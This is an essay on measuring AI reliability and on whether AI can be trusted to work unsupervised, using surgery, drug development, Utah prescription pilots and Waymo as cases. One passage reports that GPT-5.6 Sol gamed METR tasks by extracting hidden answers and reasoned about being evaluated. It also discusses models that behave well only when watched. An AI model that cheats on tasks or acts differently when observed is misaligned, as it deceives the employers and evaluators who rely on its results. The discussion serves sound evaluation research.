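p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a set of trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which it would have had a 5% chance of doing so. To show at this confidence level that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

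The table applies the rule to several targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the two strictest, which come from industrial safety and aviation.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Office work, if a failure is only as bad as a success is good |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | Minor surgery, at the patient's threshold |
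| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Dangerous failures under SIL 4, an industrial safety standard |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Catastrophic aircraft errors, per flight hour |

A single failure in n trials raises the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need 47,000 trials to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Even a system with half the permitted failure rate, one failure in 20,000 trials on average, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A bad system can also pass by chance, especially if the developer tests many versions. If twenty versions each fail once in 10,000 trials on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 30,000 trials without a failure. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried.

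Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

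Less serious harms are easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is right about deaths, but human drivers would cause about eight injuries over that distance, so a fleet's causing none would be evidence that it injures people less often than they do.

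### Life-critical software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could certify aircraft control software. They used a typical requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

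Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years of testing to show up.

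The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people make mistakes in the same difficult places.

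Testing works better when the requirement is less strict or the trials are quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, testing to even the aircraft standard would take only 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

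An AI system that reads medical scans is relatively easy to test, since testers could run thousands of stored scans overnight, though establishing the right answer for each scan would take longer. Surgery takes longer to test, but a group of hospitals that performs 100 suitable operations a day would reach 15,000 in five months. Drug development is much harder to test, because each trial of the system lasts years and no company develops thousands of drugs.

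### Errors in long tasks

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it needs a success rate of 99.99% per step (0.99^(1/100)).

Testing steps separately takes as much evidence as testing whole tasks. By the 3/n rule, testers need 30,000 steps without a failure to show a 99.99% success rate per step. Those steps make up 300 tasks, and testers would also need 300 tasks without a failure to show a 99% success rate for whole tasks.

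These calculations assume that any error ruins the task. If a system corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes about 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI agents can do longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

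That work introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays experts to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

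A 50% success rate is easy to estimate, but few employers would let a worker who fails half the time work unsupervised. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug in the test, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

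### Extrapolating to high success rates

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the missing horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If h is the half-life, the horizon for a success rate q is

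h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the half-life is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |
| 99.99% | 0.00014 | 8 seconds |

On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two working days would be 99.99% reliable only at tasks that take a person eight seconds. Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, and the horizon must double about 3.3 times to recover. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, each extra nine would take about 14 months.

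The model's prediction was far too high for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. METR initially estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and from that the model predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. This result isn't decisive, because the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours, and the model would have predicted 35 minutes from the low end. METR also later changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its method.

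A pattern across many models is more convincing. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. In the best fit for every model, the failure rate fell as the task went on. People's failure rate fell even faster, which is why they do relatively well on long tasks. Ord had noticed that people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks.

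Ord accepted the correction. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that agents' 99% horizons are probably even shorter than his model had implied. But he also called them "deeply uncertain", because METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve and the two disagree at high success rates. Hamilton found that at a 99.9% success rate, the Weibull curve gives a horizon about ten times shorter than METR's. He estimated that telling the curves apart at that level would take over 10,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228.

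Even the falling failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within every task, but half the tasks are easy for it and half are hard. Nearly all its successes on long tasks will be on easy ones, so the overall failure rate will appear to fall as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's curve can't be used to tell this agent from one that really becomes safer as it works.

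Running the same task repeatedly can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the rate falls during a task. For five leading models in an older dataset, the runs suggested that it rises, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. So a supervisor who has watched an agent work well for two hours does not yet have a good statistical reason to stop watching.

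Repeated runs also show how much of an agent's failure is due to chance. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría in which agents' 50% horizons were about 2.3 times shorter when they had to succeed in all four runs. If failure were pure chance at a constant rate, the horizons would have been four times shorter. Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones if someone can predict which tasks will cause them.

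### GPT-5.6 Sol

For the newest models, METR has trouble measuring even the 50% horizon. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, partly because it has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

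| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 99% horizon if Ord's half-life model held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10 minutes |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1 hour |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 3.9 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Someone measuring the model's capabilities might reasonably discard the runs in which it cheated, since the model might have been able to solve those tasks properly. But an employer who leaves an agent alone needs it to do the task that was set, and if it fakes the result, the employer may not find out until later. METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure is therefore the best of the three methods for a trust-based definition.

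### Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time it does a task
- robustness: whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions
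- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results and is lower when it is about to be wrong
- safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this does

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the checked version of τ-bench has 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked agents how confident they were in their answers.

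Over two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, though accuracy rose much more. Recent models were better at estimating their average success rate and broke fewer rules. But on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents handled broken tools well, but many could still do worse when a request was reworded.

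The headline result is easy to misread because the consistency score doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum. An agent could therefore become far more useful without scoring any higher for consistency. This makes sense if the aim is to separate reliability from capability, but an employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work cares about both. The newer agents did fail less often, so they had become more reliable in the everyday sense.

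The result about wrong answers matters most for oversight. A surgical system that refers difficult patients to a human surgeon has to recognise which patients are difficult, and agents had not clearly improved at recognising difficult cases on the harder benchmark.

The tests are also far too small to certify anything. Even if all five runs of the 26 airline tasks were independent and successful, those 130 successes would show only that the failure rate is below 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used just two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They recommend stricter requirements as autonomy increases, since an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but is not safe to run without supervision.

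### Changed conditions, shared failures and tests the system recognises

A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of cases in the trials. Suppose a system has completed 30,000 operations on adults without a failure, and the hospital then starts using it on children. If children make up 1% of its patients and it fails in one in ten of their operations, its overall failure rate is at least one in 1,000, ten times the rate the trials seemed to rule out. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly warns against comparing a self-driving fleet's record in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

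An updated model may fail where the old one succeeded, so strictly speaking the count of successes should restart after each update. If a trial takes five months and the developer updates the model every three, the developer will have replaced the tested model before the trial ends. A regulator could accept part of the old record, but someone would have to show that the update had not affected the relevant abilities.

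Copies of a model also share its flaws. If 10,000 surgeons each operate once a day and each independently loses one patient in 10,000, about one patient dies a day. With 10,000 copies of one model, the same average could mean no deaths for 27 years and then 10,000 in a day, because of a flaw that affects every copy. Testers could observe those copies for a decade and find nothing wrong. The n in the 3/n rule therefore has to count independent situations rather than operations, so 15,000 operations in one good month may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

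A second AI model that checks the first may not help much either. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Two language models trained on much of the same text could easily have more in common than those programs did.

The rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials as it does afterwards. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. If a system behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, 30,000 checked operations provide almost no evidence about unchecked ones. METR said it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. More trials of the same kind can't settle this, and METR thinks that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

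### Are people licensed on less evidence?

It can seem unfair to demand much more evidence from a machine than from a person. A learner driver takes a short test and isn't asked to drive 275 million miles first. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) equates a million miles with more than 80 years of driving for the average American, so 275 million would take about 22,000 years. A new surgeon has years of training but probably hasn't done 15,000 operations.

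The comparison does show that a long clean record isn't the only good reason to trust someone. We can also rely on what we already know about people. If a learner can drive through a busy town for half an hour, she can almost certainly recognise a child in the road, even if no child appears during the test. Millions of earlier drivers passed similar tests, and their records show roughly what to expect from her.

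The same statistics can account for what we already know about people. If that knowledge counts as m clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate after n more is roughly 3/(m + n). Someone whose background counts as 29,000 clean trials needs only 1,000 of her own to meet a target of 1 in 10,000. For an AI system, m should probably be small for now, because AI systems can succeed at a hard task and still fail at an easy one. It could grow if several generations of models did as well in use as they had in tests.

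People also differ from AI systems in ways that limit the damage they do. A driver is usually in the car, so she has a strong reason to avoid a crash. A bad surgeon can harm only her own patients before colleagues notice, but a hospital chain could put a bad model in all its operating theatres at once. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when one decision affects so many patients.

That evidence is also easier to get for a machine. Testers can give a copy of a model the same simulated emergency a thousand times and pool the records of every copy in use, neither of which is possible with a human surgeon.

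Surgical training may be the most useful part of the comparison. A trainee starts by assisting, then operates under supervision, which decreases as her record grows. A hospital could do the same with an AI system by reviewing every operation at first, then a random half, then a random tenth. At a tenth, it would take ten times as long to collect the same number of reviewed cases. But if the system can't tell which operations the hospital will review, those cases show how it behaves without any sign that it is being checked.

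## Where do AI systems already act without a human checking?

Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. No AI system has that much freedom in surgery or drug development, the two examples in the trust-based definition. Elsewhere in medicine, a few systems are allowed to do small, low-risk jobs alone, but many of these systems must first go through a period in which doctors approve every decision.

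### Surgery

Engineers grade surgical robots by how much they do without the surgeon. Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level scale in *Medical robotics* (2017).

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon stays in control while the robot helps, for example by steadying a tool |
| 2: Task autonomy | The robot performs a task the surgeon assigns, such as a row of stitches |
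| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans, the surgeon picks one, and the robot carries it out |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation with no human |

Only a surgical robot with Level 5 autonomy would clearly pass the surgery test, and hospitals mostly use robots at Level 1. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared since 2015. It put 86% at Level 1, 6% at Level 3, and none above Level 3.

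The best-known attempt to go further is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University. A robot performed one phase of gallbladder removal on pig gallbladders, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that lead to the organ. One AI model used camera images to select the next instruction in ordinary words, and a second turned that instruction into movements. Both had learned from recordings of people doing the same job on other pig gallbladders. The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders without human help. It was slower than an expert surgeon, but the results were comparable.

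The robot also made about six mistakes per gallbladder and corrected them itself. That is encouraging, but trying again only fixes mistakes such as a missed grip. Cutting the main bile duct, which surgeons occasionally do by accident, seriously injures the patient. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also too few to establish that the robot is reliable, since one that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

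The main result on living animals is older. Saeidi and colleagues (2022), also at Johns Hopkins, had a robot stitch together the cut ends of the intestine in four living pigs. An operator chose among plans the robot had generated, which corresponds to Level 3.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable result on a patient since, and much of the newer research concerns single tasks or better training data. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) is about tracking a surgical thread, and *SurgVIL* (2026) is about teaching robots from public videos of operations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) has the more modest aim of having a robot manage the thread while a human surgeon stitches, and concludes that this is feasible.

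Experiments on dead tissue need neither a medical licence nor malpractice insurance, so the gallbladder result doesn't show what a regulator or an insurer would require before such a robot could operate on a patient.

### Drug development

AI has got further in drug development, but only in the early stages. The most advanced example is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs.

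| Stage | What happens | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers choose a molecule in the body for the drug to act on | AI ranked the candidates, using filters that people set |
| Design | They look for a compound that affects the target | AI generated the compound |
| Preclinical tests | Laboratories test the compound in cells and animals | Done |
| Phase 1 | Volunteers, usually healthy, take it to check safety and dose | 78 people, plus a separate trial in China |
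| Phase 2 | A fairly small group of patients takes it | 71 patients in China |
| Phase 3 | Large trials test whether it works | No results yet |
| Approval | A regulator examines all the evidence | Not yet |

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe the first four stages. Their AI picked out TNIK, an enzyme that helps cause scarring. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the system had trained on biological data from patients, scientific reports and trial results. The researchers narrowed the options to a short list by adding filters that favoured targets that were new enough to patent and that a small molecule could plausibly affect.

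A second AI system then generated molecules to bind to a particular part of the enzyme. It took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a compound ready for formal preclinical work.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned patients to four equal groups. Three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All patients could stay on their usual medicines. The 12-week trial mainly tested safety. The drug was tolerable, with rare problems including liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

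The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. A difference of almost 120 mL would be valuable if it lasted, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of it. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that people live with for years. Insilico has also registered a similar trial with 60 patients in the United States.

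People made rentosertib, ran the trials and looked after the patients. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also credits AI with helping to find the target and improve the molecule, and treats the laboratory work as separate validation. Rentosertib is therefore good evidence that AI can do those two stages, but hardly any evidence that we could trust AI with the rest.

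### Checkable work and irreversible work

A molecule has to pass the same trials whether a chemist designed it, a computer generated it or someone found it by accident, so a drug regulator doesn't need to know its origin. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications leaves drug discovery out of its scope. Trial insurance similarly covers injuries to participants regardless of who or what came up with the compound.

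A company can use an AI designer it doesn't trust if tests catch most of the bad designs. Suppose 90% of the system's designs are bad, and the tests reject 99% of the bad ones and keep all the good ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 good ones and 9 bad ones survive, so testing raises the share of good designs from 10% to 92%.

Unlike a drug molecule, which can be tested before anyone swallows it, an operation can't be tested before a patient undergoes it. A surgeon could approve an AI system's plan beforehand and watch it operate on a simulator, but the real operation happens once, in a body that differs a little from all others. A system that performed 90% of its operations badly would harm 900 patients in 1,000. Trust therefore has to rest on the record and behaviour of whoever operates.

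The distinction applies to decisions rather than professions. Drug development also includes decisions that nobody can undo, such as giving the first human dose or continuing a trial after a volunteer falls ill. The tests can also miss side effects. One that appears in none of 3,000 patients who take a drug could still affect one person in 1,000.

The filter also works only if the designer doesn't control it. A system that met the trust-based definition would choose the molecule, design the trials and interpret the results. A company that allowed this would lose much of the protection that lets it use a designer it doesn't trust, and would have to rely on the regulator to notice problems.

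### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported on a programme in which AI would renew prescriptions "without physician involvement". Nine months later, doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

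The system belongs to a company called Doctronic. Utah has an office that can suspend state rules so that companies can test AI products, and it agreed not to enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic for 12 months. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and the state's later letters describe how a renewal works:

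1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment is working.
4. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI system can't start a new treatment or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections and anything that requires routine blood tests.

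The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot. Doctors first review every renewal before it goes out, then review renewals soon afterwards, and finally review a random sample. Accounts of the second phase differ. The state's letter requires clinicians to review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%. This would be worth clearing up, since the state's version means ten times as many reviewed cases.

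The state published results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the AI did | Cases | What doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | The first doctor agreed in 655 and wanted more information in 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Appropriate in 193, too cautious in 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the 720 renewals, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

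The 97% agreement rate is generous because only the disagreements went to a second doctor, whose review could raise the rate but never lower it. A second look at the other 655 might have produced new objections. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though Utah has started an independent review. On the other hand, a reviewer who asked for a blood test had not necessarily found a dangerous prescription. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

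In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the programme to stop (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Officials refused, saying that doctors were still checking everything. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

One dispute was about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but not whether the patient's kidneys have since got worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replied that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions without full records too. Comparing the AI with ordinary rather than ideal practice is reasonable. But as the memorandum concedes, missing records matter most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's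 service is for. The state recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It also wanted stricter checks for some drugs, such as blood thinners, and the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Liability was just as awkward. Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, but in its terms of service the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), although some experts think the system falls under its authority.

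In October, Utah approved three more pilots. One of them, an app from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's. It examines photographs of a patient's face and can write a first prescription for one of eight acne creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them. They will review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them, and then check at least 10% once a month.

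According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if it agrees with the reviewers at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who shouldn't get the drug at all. How strict the second condition is depends on how many such patients turn up. If they are one in twenty, the first 100 patients will include about five, and an app that misses 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would only rule out a miss rate above 11%. That may be good enough for acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be nowhere near enough for blood thinners.

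### Diagnosis

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result that no specialist has to interpret. In the trial behind the decision, which involved 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those who needed a specialist and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The missed cases matter less because the disease usually develops slowly, patients who get the all-clear are due another test in a year, and many would otherwise have had no eye examination.

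General-purpose language models have scored well against doctors on a much wider range of problems. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists eight such comparisons, including these:

| Task | Doctors | AI alone | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases | 74% | 92% | GPT-4 |
| Appropriate treatment plan after a first visit by an actor | 72% | 95% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adapted |
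| Second opinion on 76 real emergency cases | 55% | 67% | o1 |
| Diagnosis in a simulated emergency department | 78% | 88% | GPT-4o and o1-preview |

All these models are well behind the best ones of 2026, so current systems could probably do better. However, most of the tests favored the AI. Either someone had already organized the patient's information into a clear written case, or an actor typed answers into a chat window that the doctors weren't used to. The emergency cases were real, and both the AI and the doctors scored lower on them. The commentary concludes that the studies don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

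Average scores can also hide dangerous answers. The commentary cites a benchmark called NOHARM, which tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had consulted a specialist. The models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other tests. An employer choosing a system to work unsupervised would learn more from these results than from the table above.

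In the first study in the table, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely better than doctors without it and far below GPT-4 alone. This suggests that having a human in the loop isn't always safer, since we can't assume a doctor and an AI together will do better than either alone. But the doctors were using GPT-4 as a reference rather than checking its finished answers, so the study doesn't show that review is useless.

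### Driving

Waymo has moved from cars with a human at the wheel to cars without one. The latest analysis on its website covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

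It says the first figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 over the same distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo. These numbers are too large for luck to explain the difference, even though 270 million miles is only about the distance RAND thought necessary to draw conclusions about deaths.

The choice of benchmark affects the comparison more than luck does. At RAND's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 210 injuries over the distance Waymo drove, hardly more than Waymo's 185 crashes. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because the national rate includes motorways, where injuries per mile are rarer, and leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo compares itself with people driving in the same areas, which is much more sensible, but readers have to trust that it has estimated their crash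 rate properly.

A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles also found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage over 25 million miles. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on how Waymo classifies a crash.

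Critics point out that Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that this can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of the miles Americans drive in a year. That objection is weak because a small share of the total can still be a large enough sample, as in polling. A better objection would be that the miles come from a few cities, mostly warm ones, and provide little evidence about safety in snow or on country roads.

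Regulators also removed the human from self-driving cars in steps. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public, and a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, which is partly why outsiders can check its figures. A car can still request advice from remote staff when it can't interpret a situation, but it keeps control of the driving.

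Waymo's cars have a low crash rate, but the whole fleet shared a fault. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because the cars had been driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal since children may be crossing.

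## Is trustworthiness part of general intelligence?

People trust Waymo's cars with their lives without thinking the cars are generally intelligent. Large language models can discuss almost any subject, but hospitals don't let them operate on patients. Supporters of performance definitions can take these examples as evidence that intelligence and trustworthiness are separate properties. Supporters of a trust-based definition can reply that a system hasn't yet matched human intelligence if people won't trust it to act alone.

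### Potential and deployment

Morris and colleagues, who devised the DeepMind scale that runs from Emerging to Superhuman, think a definition of AGI should "focus on potential, not deployment". In their view, a system that has shown it can do the required tasks well enough is an AGI, even if nobody ever uses it. Otherwise, whether a system counts as AGI could depend on things that have nothing to do with the system. For example, if AGI meant AI that had replaced half of all office workers, a law against dismissing office workers could prevent a system from counting as AGI even if it could do their jobs.

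The principle also makes testing safer, because developers can test a dangerous ability in an isolated environment. If the definition required deployment, they would have to release a system to find out whether it was an AGI.

Most of this argument doesn't count against the trust-based definition, which depends on whether people would be right to rely on a system, not on whether they do. But Morris and colleagues also include safety with the legal and social obstacles to deployment that a definition should ignore, and that seems too hasty. A hospital might reject a surgical system because patients dislike robots or because the system kills one patient in fifty, and only the second reason concerns how well it performs surgery.

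Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, according to how people and the AI divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | What would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with pencil and paper | Nothing |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
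| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while a person guides it or does parts of the task | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI acts fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

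Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but people can still choose a lower level. Even if fully self-driving cars become common, a driving examiner will need to see the learner drive.

Level 5 comes close to the trust-based definition. Morris and colleagues assume that a system at this level behaves as people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should. But they make such trustworthiness a condition for letting a system act alone, not for calling it an AGI.

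Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate ability from autonomy even more sharply. They describe an agent with a fixed model, tools, working environment and request, and show how its designers could set it to any of five levels of autonomy. The agent's ability is the same at every level, so its autonomy is a design decision. The levels range from the user as an "operator", who manages the planning or approves actions in advance, to the user as an "observer", who watches and can do little except shut the agent down in an emergency.

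### The able swindler

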